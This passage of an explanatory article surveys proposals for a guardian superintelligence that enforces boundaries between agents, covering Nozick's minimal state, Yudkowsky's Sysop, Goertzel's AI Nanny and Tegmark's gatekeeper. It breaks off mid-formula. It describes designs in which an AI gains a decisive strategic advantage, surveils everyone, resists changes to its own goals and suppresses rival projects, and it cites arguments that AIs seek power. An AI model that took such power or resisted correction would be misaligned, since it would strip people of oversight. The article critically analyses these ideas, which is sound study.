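# Guardian AI with a minimal mandate: proposals for a superintelligence that only enforces boundaries between agents

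## What a minimal guardian is, and where the idea comes from

A guardian AI with a minimal mandate is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only job is to stop agents from interfering with one another. An agent can be a person, a community, a state or another AI. Each agent has a domain, which is everything it alone may decide about, such as its body, mind, property or territory. The edge of the domain is its boundary, and crossing it without the agent's consent is a boundary violation. The guardian prevents these violations, or the worst of them, and otherwise leaves agents to do as they please. Its mandate is the list of things it must prevent or protect, and it may not act on anything else. Nobody has built such a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched one called the Sysop in 2001, and other writers proposed several more between 2022 and 2026.

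Suppose a woman wants to give away everything she owns and join an austere religious order where most people think she will be miserable. A benevolent AI ruler, built to pursue people's good, would have a reason to stop her or at least steer her elsewhere. A guardian would have no reason to intervene, because she is not violating anyone's boundaries. It would have one if the order locked the gate when she tried to leave. Benevolent rule comes in degrees. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought's essay on governing space settlement, presents the most extreme form as an alternative to a guardian, with a sovereign AI of immense wisdom making every important decision itself.

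A guardian also differs from an assistant that obeys an owner. A perfectly obedient assistant would help its owner seize a neighbour's land, but a guardian would stop the seizure whoever ordered it, including the people who paid for the guardian. It follows its mandate and whatever amendment rule its builders gave it, which is the procedure for changing the mandate or retiring the guardian.

### The power the job requires

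A guardian has to be stronger than whatever it restrains, which could include armies and other AIs. The usual candidate is therefore a superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. The guardian would also need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no rival or alliance of rivals could resist. In a design by Forethought, a research organisation, a guardian travels aboard each space probe and keeps such an advantage over the colony that the probe founds.

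An agency in that position comes close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of the world it governs, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also described something very like a minimal guardian, a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day because it acted only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security.

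For Bostrom, a singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers may fail to solve, such as arms races or a race to colonise space in which the competitors use up the resources they are racing for. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run country loses people to emigration, its competitors overtake it, and its citizens can see better-run places and copy them. None of these correctives would work under a bad singleton, which might also last for ever if surveillance and other security technology let it prevent every internal challenge.

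A minimal guardian needs the power to defeat threats to itself. Its designers would prefer that it not use its power over taxes and territory. But a mandate limits how a guardian uses its strength and does little to reduce that strength, so a machine that could turn back any army could presumably also collect any tax.

### Nozick's night-watchman state

The political model comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the only justifiable state is a minimal one, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. Classical liberal theory already called this the night-watchman state, and several of the AI proposals use the same name. Nozick's state may not force some citizens to help others or restrict people's choices for their own good. The ban on paternalism carries over to a guardian largely unchanged.

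The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes the rights behind this state as negative. They forbid others to do certain things to a person but don't require anyone to do anything for her, and they hold before any government or social contract exists. Nozick pictured them as a line that "circumscribes an area in moral space around an individual". For John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose work Nozick built on, natural rights determine where the line runs. Other theories draw it on other grounds. A person can consent to let others cross the line. A punch on the nose violates a right in the street but not in a boxing match, because the boxer has agreed to the fight. Anything that enforces such lines therefore needs information about what people have agreed to, as well as what is happening to them.

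Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do, including the state, even when breaking them would prevent more violations than it caused. He rejected the alternative of minimizing the total number of times these lines are crossed, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", because it could license an official to punish an innocent man to calm a mob that was about to burn down a neighbourhood. He argued that people are separate, and that there is no larger social being for whom one person's loss is made up by another's gain.

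The argument is weaker than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a utilitarian need not believe in any social being and can hold that harm should be as low as possible, whoever suffers it. Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of the moral basis of rights, and he left open whether side constraints give way in the face of catastrophe. A guardian's designers would have to choose between minimising violations and imposing strict side constraints. An AI instructed to minimise violations might search a thousand innocent people's homes to find one bomb, while an AI under strict side constraints could use force on the bomber but would have to leave the homes alone.

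Nozick derived the state in reply to anarchists, above all the economist Murray Rothbard. Eric Mack revisited Rothbard's challenge in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary. Anarchists reasonably ask what right the state has to punish thieves and then punish private people for doing the same, if private people may also punish thieves.

Nozick began by imagining a world with no state, where people defend their own rights and judge their own disputes. They form groups for mutual protection, but everyone is always on call and any quarrelsome member can summon the rest. Some people therefore start businesses that sell protection, and these agencies investigate complaints before acting on them. Eventually, clients of different agencies get into a dispute, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins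 near its own base, clients move or switch agencies until each agency has its own territory. If neither can win, they set up a common court to avoid the expense of more fighting. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of judgement and enforcement, though nobody planned it.

Nozick argued that the market for protection, unlike most others, tips towards a single supplier because the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else is. Rival protectors also fight each other, which rival sellers in other markets seldom do. Buyers can make do with slightly worse bread, but a slightly weaker protector loses the fight and leaves its clients unprotected.

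The winning agency is not yet a state, because a few independents still enforce their own rights, sometimes against the agency's clients. As part of the protection its clients pay for, the agency forbids the independents to use methods it considers unreliable or unfair. Nozick argued that it claims no special right in doing so, since anyone may resist an unreliable judge. But only the strongest party can enforce its own opinion of which judges are unreliable, so the agency acquires a de facto monopoly that nobody granted it. Nozick called the result an ultraminimal state, which monopolises force but protects only its customers. It becomes the minimal state when it also protects the independents, to compensate them for the ban.

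The AI proposals rely most on the theory's monopoly on violence. Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* reduces the night-watchman state to two duties, protecting people from rights violations and preserving the monopoly on violence that makes this protection possible, and applies both at the scale of geopolitics. A rival superintelligence poses the same problem for Neyman's guardian as a private enforcer does for Nozick's state, because a protector that tolerates an equal can no longer guarantee protection.

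Parts of Nozick's argument do not apply to a guardian AI. His state, if it is legitimate, is legitimate because it grows out of many separate choices without violating anyone's rights. Somebody would have to build a guardian on purpose, so its legitimacy needs another source, perhaps a treaty. Nozick's agencies also depend on cooperation. He observed that an openly predatory agency would have a harder time than a state does, because its victims would feel no duty to pay its taxes or fight its battles. A superintelligence might not need people's taxes or their help in fighting.

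### The appeal of a short mandate

The positive case starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live. Nozick listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Emma Goldman, Frank Sinatra and the reader's own parents, and asked what single society would be best for all of them, including whether it would be rural or urban, austere or luxurious, devout or not. He found the idea of one best answer incredible. Such people could instead share a framework that allows a wide range of communities, from monastic to libertine. Anyone may found a community, join one whose members will have them, and leave when they like, but no community may invade another. Even a believer in one particular utopia has a reason to accept this framework, since he expects sensible people to choose his utopia freely once they have seen it working.

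Nozick also argued that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, no one knows enough to design it. A filter requires less knowledge than a design, because its makers need to know only some conditions that nobody should violate. People then try out different ways of living and abandon the ones that go badly. A short mandate leaves the future open in the sense that the guardian's builders do not have to know how things ought to turn out.

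The same case is more urgent in the AI proposals. Neyman expects the period around the first superintelligence to be frightening even if engineers can make AIs reliably do what their designers intend. Small groups could use powerful AI for bioterrorism, and a state that saw an enemy about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might start a nuclear war to prevent it. Governments that agree on very little, such as those of the United States and China, might all prefer a guardian that keeps the peace. Neyman argues that because the guardian would do little else, it would involve almost no lock-in, meaning decisions or arrangements that later generations cannot undo.

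Forethought is more cautious. It accepts that installing guardians is itself a lock-in event, but argues that this may be close to the least lock-in that avoids catastrophe. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only its narrow code.

Nearly everyone can agree that they should not be invaded, and a minimal guardian relies on that agreement. But they may mean different things by "invaded", and the guardian has to act on one meaning.

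### Five questions for every proposal

Nozick also raised the problem of how to select a central authority and ensure that it does only what it should, but he set it aside because he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. That was fair in a book about states, which people can resist and sometimes overthrow, but it is harder to excuse in a plan for a guardian that nobody could overpower. The proposals differ a good deal when compared on the same five questions.

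1. Whose domains does the guardian protect? It might protect individual people, as Nozick's state does, or it might protect countries and leave each government to deal with its own citizens. There is also the matter of who counts at all: children, people not yet born, AIs.

2. What counts as a violation? Murder and invasion are easy cases. Extortion, propaganda and a dangerous experiment that happens to harm nobody are not. A mandate can name a few catastrophes, or it can state a general rule and leave the guardian, or a court, to apply it.

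3. What may the guardian do to stop a violation? It could warn, disable weapons, block an action in advance or punish afterwards. Nozick's problem returns here as well, since the guardian may sometimes be able to protect many boundaries only by crossing one.

4. What must the guardian know and control? Anything that prevents harm before it happens has to see the harm coming, which means surveillance of some kind. Staying ahead of every rival may also mean control over other people's computers, factories or research.

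5. Who can change the guardian? If the amendment rule is too easy to use, someone will capture the guardian, and if it is too hard, the builders' mistakes become permanent. Nozick wanted the details of his framework open to revision and its voluntary character fixed for good. The question matters even for a guardian that never misbehaves, because on one view of freedom, which philosophers call non-domination, people are unfree whenever someone holds unchecked power over them, used or not.

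## The Sysop: one operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky worked out the Sysop around 2000 and 2001. By the end of that period he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Sysop" is old computing slang for a system operator, the person with full control of a shared machine. The fullest account, which begins with a novel, takes up a few pages of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long document about building an AI that stays benevolent while it rewrites its own code.

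In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, most people are uploads, minds that run on computers. They live in polises, computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of citizens or more, and the polises form a coalition. Everyone is free, rich and immortal, and nobody makes war. Yudkowsky admired the book but complained that Egan never explains the peace. One aggressor is enough to start a war, and in the twentieth century weapons far outpaced defences. He did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage at the limit of technology, but he thought independent polises were a bad idea either way.

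### If attack beats defence

Suppose every new superintelligence founds its own polis with its own idea of good conduct, and people choose one to live in. Most of the AIs are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one is evil and aggressive, and it absorbs everyone not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

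He gave no numbers, but the arithmetic is easy to supply. If each AI has a chance p of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among n AIs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them are harmless. If p is 1%, the result is 63% for 100 AIs and 99% for 500. Making AIs ten times safer mostly buys time. At p = 0.1%, 500 AIs give 39%, and it takes about 4,600 to reach 99%.

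The formula assumes that the AIs fail independently, and they might not. If every builder copied one design, perhaps all the AIs would be safe or none would, and the chance of an aggressor among 100 AIs could be close to the 1% chance for a single AI. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but builders learn. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each new AI, the total risk would never exceed 2%, however many AIs were built. The deck of cards is a slightly unfair comparison because a deck is known to contain an ace.

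The argument depends more on the assumption that one aggressor can win. Suppose each of 100 AIs had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, and it took ten aggressors to overcome the rest. The chance of there being at least ten would be less than one in ten million. Human societies survive many murderers because other people can stop them. The argument holds only if weapons are so powerful that the first strike is decisive, or if one AI can outgrow its neighbours before they can react.

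With n equal to 1, the formula gives a single Sysop a 1% risk, compared with 99% for 500 polises. That lower risk is the whole attraction of having one system, and Forethought later applied the same reasoning to space colonies. But if the 1% outcome happens, nobody is left to resist.

Yudkowsky had already argued for a single system in 2000, on purely selfish grounds. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, den Otter wanted to upload and become a superintelligence rather than hand control to an AI. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that if a thousand people had the same plan, they would fight until one was left, so each had a 0.1% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky added that even the Andromeda galaxy was too close to be a safe refuge. In another message, Yudkowsky put the chance of a Sysop working at 30% or more and said that all that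 mattered was which of the two chances was larger. When den Otter asked where the 30% came from, Yudkowsky admitted to having made it up. A few days later, Yudkowsky defended only a range of 10% to 70%.

Yudkowsky made a better argument in the same exchange when he asked den Otter to choose between a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system and a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. Both options give the same expected amount of matter, so anyone who doubts that a billion times more matter would bring a billion times more enjoyment should take the guaranteed share. Would-be superintelligences therefore need a peace treaty and something to enforce it. But the share is guaranteed only if the Sysop works, and Yudkowsky himself estimated that it might well fail.

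### If defence beats attack

Yudkowsky conceded to den Otter that if defence had an absolute advantage, all the rival superintelligences would be safe, though he thought such an advantage extraordinarily unlikely. By 2001 he treated the question as open, but he also disliked the idea of a world with perfect defences, because they would protect a bad polis as effectively as a good one. The rulers of what he called a hell polis could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could intervene.

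This argument avoids the main weakness of the other one because a hell polis doesn't have to conquer anybody. If each polis has a 1% chance of becoming one, 500 polises will almost certainly include at least one, and it will persist.

It also requires much more of the guardian. A guardian that only kept the peace between polises would leave a hell polis alone, because nobody outside it is in danger. The Sysop has to protect individuals, even from their own creators, and it has to see inside every community. Nozick's framework relied on people's right to leave, which is little use to a mind that is confined to a sealed computer and may not know there is anywhere else to go. Yudkowsky accepted that the Sysop would need this access. Even if the Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to remain biological, he expected the Sysop to keep a presence there, which he hoped would be unobtrusive,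 to make sure that nobody built a hell polis or tormented an AI on a home computer.

### How it would work

Yudkowsky guessed that a benevolent AI, which he called the Transition Guide, would develop nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, by the quickest route available. It would then turn itself into the Sysop or build one. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines, then offer every living person a choice of uploading and receiving one six-billionth of the solar system, staying on Earth, or staying for a while to think about it. Because this offer would come after the Sysop was already in place, nobody would have asked people whether they wanted one.

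Each share would have about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and most of that mass would come from the Sun. Rich and poor would get equal shares. Leaving the Earth to those who stayed would reduce everyone else's shares very little. Yudkowsky thought this fair if those who stayed made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the solar system's mass, which works out to roughly 18,000 people.

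Owners would control their property through an interface. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, explained that a person's commands to their own computing matter would pass through the Sysop, which would return an error if a command violated somebody's rights. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of a man who hates interference. He could do anything he liked with his own matter and would not notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Communities could run their own virtual operating systems on top of the Sysop, but the Sysop would step in if someone used one to create and abuse a conscious being. Yudkowsky admitted that the picture sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

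This Sysop would need no police or prisons, because it would block harmful acts and leave the person alone. To do that, it would have to be present in every object that could become a weapon. In a message to the same list, Yudkowsky called the material of the solar system SysopMatter, which seems like ordinary matter and behaves as its owner wishes until the owner tries to hurt someone. Unmodified human bodies probably wouldn't need to contain it.

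One of the rules concerns reproduction, because uploads could copy themselves very fast. If the Sysop redivided the solar system every time a new person appeared, anyone could collect more shares by making more copies, and humanity might become poor within seconds. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the matter once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership from then on. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give them at least one "minimum living space", perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe. A woman who owned ten such spaces could create nine children or copies and keep one space for herself, without making anyone else poorer.

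He offered this only to show that the problem has a solution. But the Sysop would have to register property and issue licenses as well as enforce boundaries, and the whole arrangement would depend on an initial division of property that many people would dispute.

### A prediction about what a good AI would choose

In September 2000 Yudkowsky, in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, still wrote of building a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights". By the following spring nobody was to instruct it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, programmers build a benevolent AI, and that AI works out for itself whether a Sysop would be a good thing. Yudkowsky predicted that it would say yes, but he did not count the Sysop as a moral principle. It was a means, and he listed findings that would defeat it:

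- Independent polises would produce neither an unstoppable aggressor nor a hell polis.
- These things would happen, but a Sysop would not help.
- No single entity can be trusted with power, or putting all the eggs in one basket is unsafe.
- It is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule on everybody, including this one.
- The frustration of people who hate living under a Sysop would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises.

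If any of these held, a benevolent AI would leave civilisations independent. Yudkowsky called them all factual statements, but at least two are at least partly moral judgments. No experiment could settle whether imposing a single moral rule is unacceptable, and the last item requires someone to weigh the annoyance of billions of free people against the agony of prisoners. Nozick's side constraints would forbid that sort of trade-off.

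The list also shows that no mandate binds the Sysop, so it is not strictly a guardian with a minimal mandate. It is a superintelligence that aims to do good in general and has concluded that it will do the most good by enforcing boundaries and otherwise not interfering. If it reached a different conclusion, it could act differently. That gives humanity a way out of a mistaken design, but both the correction and the Sysop's continued restraint depend on the AI's own judgement.

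### Objections on the mailing lists

Gordon Worley, a fellow list member, objected to the interface in *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) because the machines and the computing matter would be his own. He said he would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage. Ownership is a poor defence of the laser, since owning a gun doesn't entitle anyone to fire it at a neighbour. Worley has a better case about permission, because every command he gave to his own property would have to go through somebody else's interface, even if the answer were nearly always yes.

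Yudkowsky challenged his critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, named leaving. He pointed out that to prevent conspiracies, the Sysop must be able to out-think any group of its clients, so it has to keep growing as they grow. Over an endless future, it might go wrong in some way that nobody foresaw. He asked whether a person could split off a private universe and leave the Sysop behind for good, or whether everyone could agree to get rid of it. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would drop the role if the arrangement were failing, and that people could then leave, but he had in mind a catastrophe in which the alternative was extinction. In ordinary times, nobody could leave. The same evening he told another correspondent that a starship would be no escape, because the ship and the tools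 aboard would be SysopMatter too. He could hardly have said otherwise, because if anyone could leave freely, a torturer could leave and create new victims elsewhere.

Other correspondents tried hard cases. Justin Corwin wanted to simulate some minds of roughly human intelligence for game theory research. Most of them would get hurt, and Corwin would delete them all at the end. Yudkowsky said no, and that Corwin would have to run the simulation too coarsely for any person to form in it. Robert Bradbury proposed manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would fall apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of agreeing to this. Yudkowsky thought it looked "blazingly evil" but allowed that it might be acceptable if some real woman, without pressure or false beliefs, had agreed to let people use copies of her in this way. He added that the question was how far people expected the Sysop to decide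 such things correctly. This concedes a lot, because the short rule "No harm without consent" leaves the guardian to settle who counts as a person and what counts as consent. Samantha Atkins had already pressed this point in her own *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (Atkins, 2000), asking how Yudkowsky would define individual rights, whether the Sysop would overrule people for their own good, and what it would do with the inevitable rebels.

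The most thorough attack came from the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, who argued in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001) that the Sysop was an old idea, the enlightened despot, in a science-fiction setting. Such despots fail because they need accurate information about everybody. An AI would need to process about as much information as the whole society it watched, and it would have to become more complex whenever something in that society did. Either growth stops or society spends most of its resources on monitoring itself. It may also be undecidable whether some things are dangerous, meaning that no finite computation can settle the question. The Sysop would then have to forbid everything it could not check or let some threats through. Worse, it might meet a threat it could not handle, after preventing the dispersal that would have let some people survive. Sandberg preferred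 a messy, evolving society in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge, and he rejected the idea that the only alternative to a Sysop was death.

Brian Atkins (2001) of the Singularity Institute defended the scheme, comparing the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which rules out certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent single being in its territory. It could keep a record of whatever it had already examined, put copies of itself in different places, and simulate anything unfamiliar to see how it behaved.

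Neither man had figures for the resources monitoring would require, though Brian Atkins did not address Fehlinger's point that the clients might combine. Sandberg has the stronger argument on undecidable threats, because a simulation shows only what a thing does while the simulation runs, not what it would do afterwards. If the unfamiliar thing is a person, a detailed enough simulation might also be a person, created by the Sysop for testing. Sandberg's objection is weaker against the interface in *Creating Friendly AI*, which does not need to predict the laser if it can block the command to fire. The objection is more serious for slow dangers, such as a disease or a political movement, that do nothing recognisably wrong until it is too late.

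By December the Sysop's defenders were claiming it could do more than prevent violence. On SL4, another mailing list for discussing advanced AI, Jeff Bone had raised the danger of earthquakes. Brian Atkins replied that a superintelligence could probably abolish them, that the purpose of a Sysop was the most perfect universe possible, and that preventing even 10% of bad things would be worthwhile. In *Re: Sysop yet again*, Bone (2001) answered that no definition of the most perfect universe would satisfy everyone, that "safe" is a subjective judgement, and that safety always requires giving up some liberty. Bone supported the institute's work, and the warning seems fair. Preventing earthquakes is useful, but it goes beyond enforcing boundaries between agents.

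### What Yudkowsky kept and what he gave up

That same month, Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the idea. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he wrote in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001). His reason was that a substantial minority of people could not hear about the Sysop without imagining a tribal chief who grants favours and enjoys meddling, and he was tired of fighting that instinct. In another post that day, he still maintained that a non-human mind with no wish to interfere could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. Worley had by then suggested a version in which the underlying system was not conscious, which Yudkowsky thought easier for people to accept but less plausible. He still saw one use for the scenario, as evidence that the problem of war between superintelligences had at least one conceivable solution.

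Yudkowsky later changed his mind more fundamentally. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. This was only a starting procedure, which could replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to want. Yudkowsky still liked a small set of universal background rules that people could learn and rely on, but he now treated it as one guess about a nice place to live and kept it out of the starting procedure.

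Yudkowsky objected to starting by giving every individual a protected sphere, because the step could not be reversed. A collective procedure can later decide to divide the world into private domains, but a system that begins with them has no way to decide that it drew them wrongly, so any mistake would be permanent. His example was a six-month-old baby, who may have no wish to become a human adult. An AI that respected only the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into something else entirely, over its parents' protests. Yudkowsky had once been what he called a "protected memory" libertarian, opposed to even the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure, because so much of human nature depends on people affecting each other uninvited.

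Yudkowsky also would not write a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights, but admitted that they might not. If only 20% of people cared about fairness, the other 80% could, without harming themselves, adopt a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. Preventing a hell polis had been a reason to build the Sysop in 2001, but three years later Yudkowsky called this outcome a "real possibility" under his own plan. The remaining protection was a "Last Judge", who might look at the result before the AI acted irrevocably and could stop it but not edit it.

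Yudkowsky held to this in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where he wrote that programmers must not give an AI their personal philosophy, including libertarianism. His own idea of a good superintelligence was still close to the Sysop. It would set up a world that worked by better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish when no longer needed, but he believed he must not program that in. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the post was answering, commented that even a preference for a fair procedure is one person's preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that dividing a pie equally is not equivalent to seizing all of it. Equal division is fairer, but Hanson was asking what gave anyone the authority to divide the pie, and the reply doesn't address that.

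Yudkowsky's recent warnings concern an earlier step, building the superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an article on a debate in which he and Sandberg took part, reports his belief that a superintelligence built with the opaque methods behind today's language models would inevitably cause human extinction. He had already written in 2004 that what a designer wants an AI to do is irrelevant without a technical solution to building a benevolent one.

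## Guardians with one main prohibition: Goertzel's AI Nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper

Yudkowsky's proposals all depended on knowing how to build a benevolent superintelligence. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) argued that this was far beyond the science of the day and that people should first build something more modest, which he called an AI Nanny. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including superintelligence, for up to 200 years and then give up control. Before then, people could work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machines far smarter than humans begin to change the world faster than anyone can predict.

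Goertzel doubted that agreements could stop technological development. He expected that if the United States gave up AI and synthetic biology, China and Russia would see an opportunity. Doing great damage also takes less and less money and skill, and he asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He thought governments were too slow to monitor these threats, so a machine would have to do it. He also thought a permanent or very long ban on new technology was undesirable, so the Nanny had to be temporary. His most disputed claim is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably produce a good Singularity.

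The philosopher David Chalmers thought that if no Singularity came within a few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or human-level AIs had abandoned the effort. Goertzel's 2012 journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* presented the Nanny as one way this could happen. The article allowed for a Nanny that prevented the Singularity permanently as well as one that delayed it, which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's earlier objection to permanent bans.

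### The Nanny's goals

The article described the Nanny's intelligence as "mildly superhuman". The 2011 essay put it about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which isn't very mild, given how little say apes have in what people do to them. The Nanny would watch the world through powerful surveillance systems, online and physical. It would control a huge force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals:

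- resist any change to its own goals;
- resist rapid changes to its own intelligence;
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals;
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
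- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

No item in the Nanny's mandate directly requires it to stop people from attacking one another. It would have a reason to prevent murder and war because they cause involuntary deaths, but the same reason applies to mountaineering accidents. The Nanny is therefore partly a welfare agency, and its welfare goals widen its main prohibition. A guardian concerned only with security might ban rival AIs and engineered plagues, but one that must also help abolish disease has a reason to suppress a new recreational drug that ruins the health of adults who willingly take it.

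*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes a Goertzel design with a narrower mandate, called the Singularity Steward or "Big Brother AI". It would monitor the whole world specifically to prevent technologies that could endanger humanity, and would have no duty to feed people or cure disease.

The Nanny's respect for majority opinion is also a weak substitute for boundaries like Nozick's, which protect a person no matter how many people want to cross them. If 40% of people would object to an action, the inhibition might not apply, and a small religious community could never trigger it alone.

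The handover is the closest thing to an amendment rule, but it transfers power to another machine, not back to people. The goal list requires only that the successor be more intelligent. Somebody would have to develop it while the Nanny was suppressing technologies that threatened the Nanny's own work, so the Nanny would presumably have to supervise the project. Goertzel suggested that if nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. They could do that only if they had control when the term ended, and the goal list doesn't give it to them.

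### Objections and replies

Critics told Goertzel that the research was too hard. On the difficulty of building an AI somewhat smarter than people, he cited a survey at a 2009 conference, where a fair share of the experts expected human-level AI within a few decades. He thought a Nanny might take a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. Progress since then has supported his optimism about AI.

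His answer about turning such an AI into a Nanny has held up less well. He expected little trouble with systems that represent their goals explicitly, the kind he worked on, and thought they would probably come first. He conceded that the problem could be serious for an AI modelled closely on the human brain, whose designers had a weak understanding of its workings. Today's leading systems are large neural networks. They are not copies of brains, but their designers also understand them only in part, so nobody can simply type in seven goals and know that the system will pursue them.

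LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a benevolent superintelligence. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to make than a benevolent superintelligence. He found it wholly implausible because a benevolent superintelligence has to preserve its goals while rewriting itself to become vastly smarter, whereas the Nanny would hardly rewrite itself. One reader, commenting on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*, agreed that a Nanny would probably require less understanding to build, but thought Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design one that worked.

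Goertzel's proposal avoids one very hard problem, but the Nanny's builders would still have to specify what they wanted and get the machine to pursue it. His welfare goals make that harder. For example, the Nanny could prevent many involuntary deaths by confining everyone indoors. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to the problem of imprecise goals. The Nanny is supposed to listen when people tell it that it has misunderstood, but he accepted that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

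Other critics asked why the Nanny wouldn't become a dictator. Goertzel replied that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. This is a good answer to the fear of greed, but it doesn't refute AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs of almost any kind would seek resources and power. Goertzel said that argument was mainly evolutionary and so wouldn't apply to a machine without equals. But Yampolskiy describes Omohundro's argument as an economic one, that a rational machine will protect itself and acquire resources. More resources would help a Nanny abolish scarcity whether or not it had competitors, and its goals require it to suppress threats to its work.

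The Nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel compared the Nanny to a clever, friendly person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison is too comforting, because chimpanzees have never built anything smarter than themselves, while the people being supervised would already have built the Nanny. The Nanny would have to catch a project early, before the new machine could outwit it. Even before that, as one of the essay's readers objected, several groups might reach human-level AI at about the same time, and the Nanny might not be the strongest of the resulting systems.

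Goertzel conceded that installing a Nanny would take either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission, and he thought both conceivable. He argued that its builders would have a reason not to secretly program it to obey them, because others who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password. He also recommended an open, international and democratic project. He replied only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

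The objection about delay is that people might learn how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. The word "within" in the goal list's 200-year limit seems to permit an early handover, but Goertzel accepted the premise and recommended patience. If the Nanny was working well, he said, people would not be dying in the meantime and would be having a pretty good time. His answer therefore depends on the welfare goals. About 60 million people die each year, and at that rate 180 years would bring nearly 11 billion deaths. Anyone proposing a guardian that only prohibited things would have to justify any of those deaths that a safe superintelligence could have prevented.

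Goertzel called his own proposal odious in the way that government is odious but apparently necessary. He asked for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

### A gatekeeper against other superintelligences

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a guardian with a much shorter mandate in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book that sets out twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute. In one, people create a superintelligence called the gatekeeper, whose goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and some people have merged with machines.

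Such a guardian would need to find and stop projects that might produce a rival, perhaps by disabling a computer or spoiling an experiment. It could ignore almost everything else people do, including what the people it stopped did next. The limit on the robots makes sense because a million machines as capable as human engineers could start work on a better machine.

"As little as necessary" is less precise than it sounds. One way to write the goal is

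minimise I, subject to P ≤ ε

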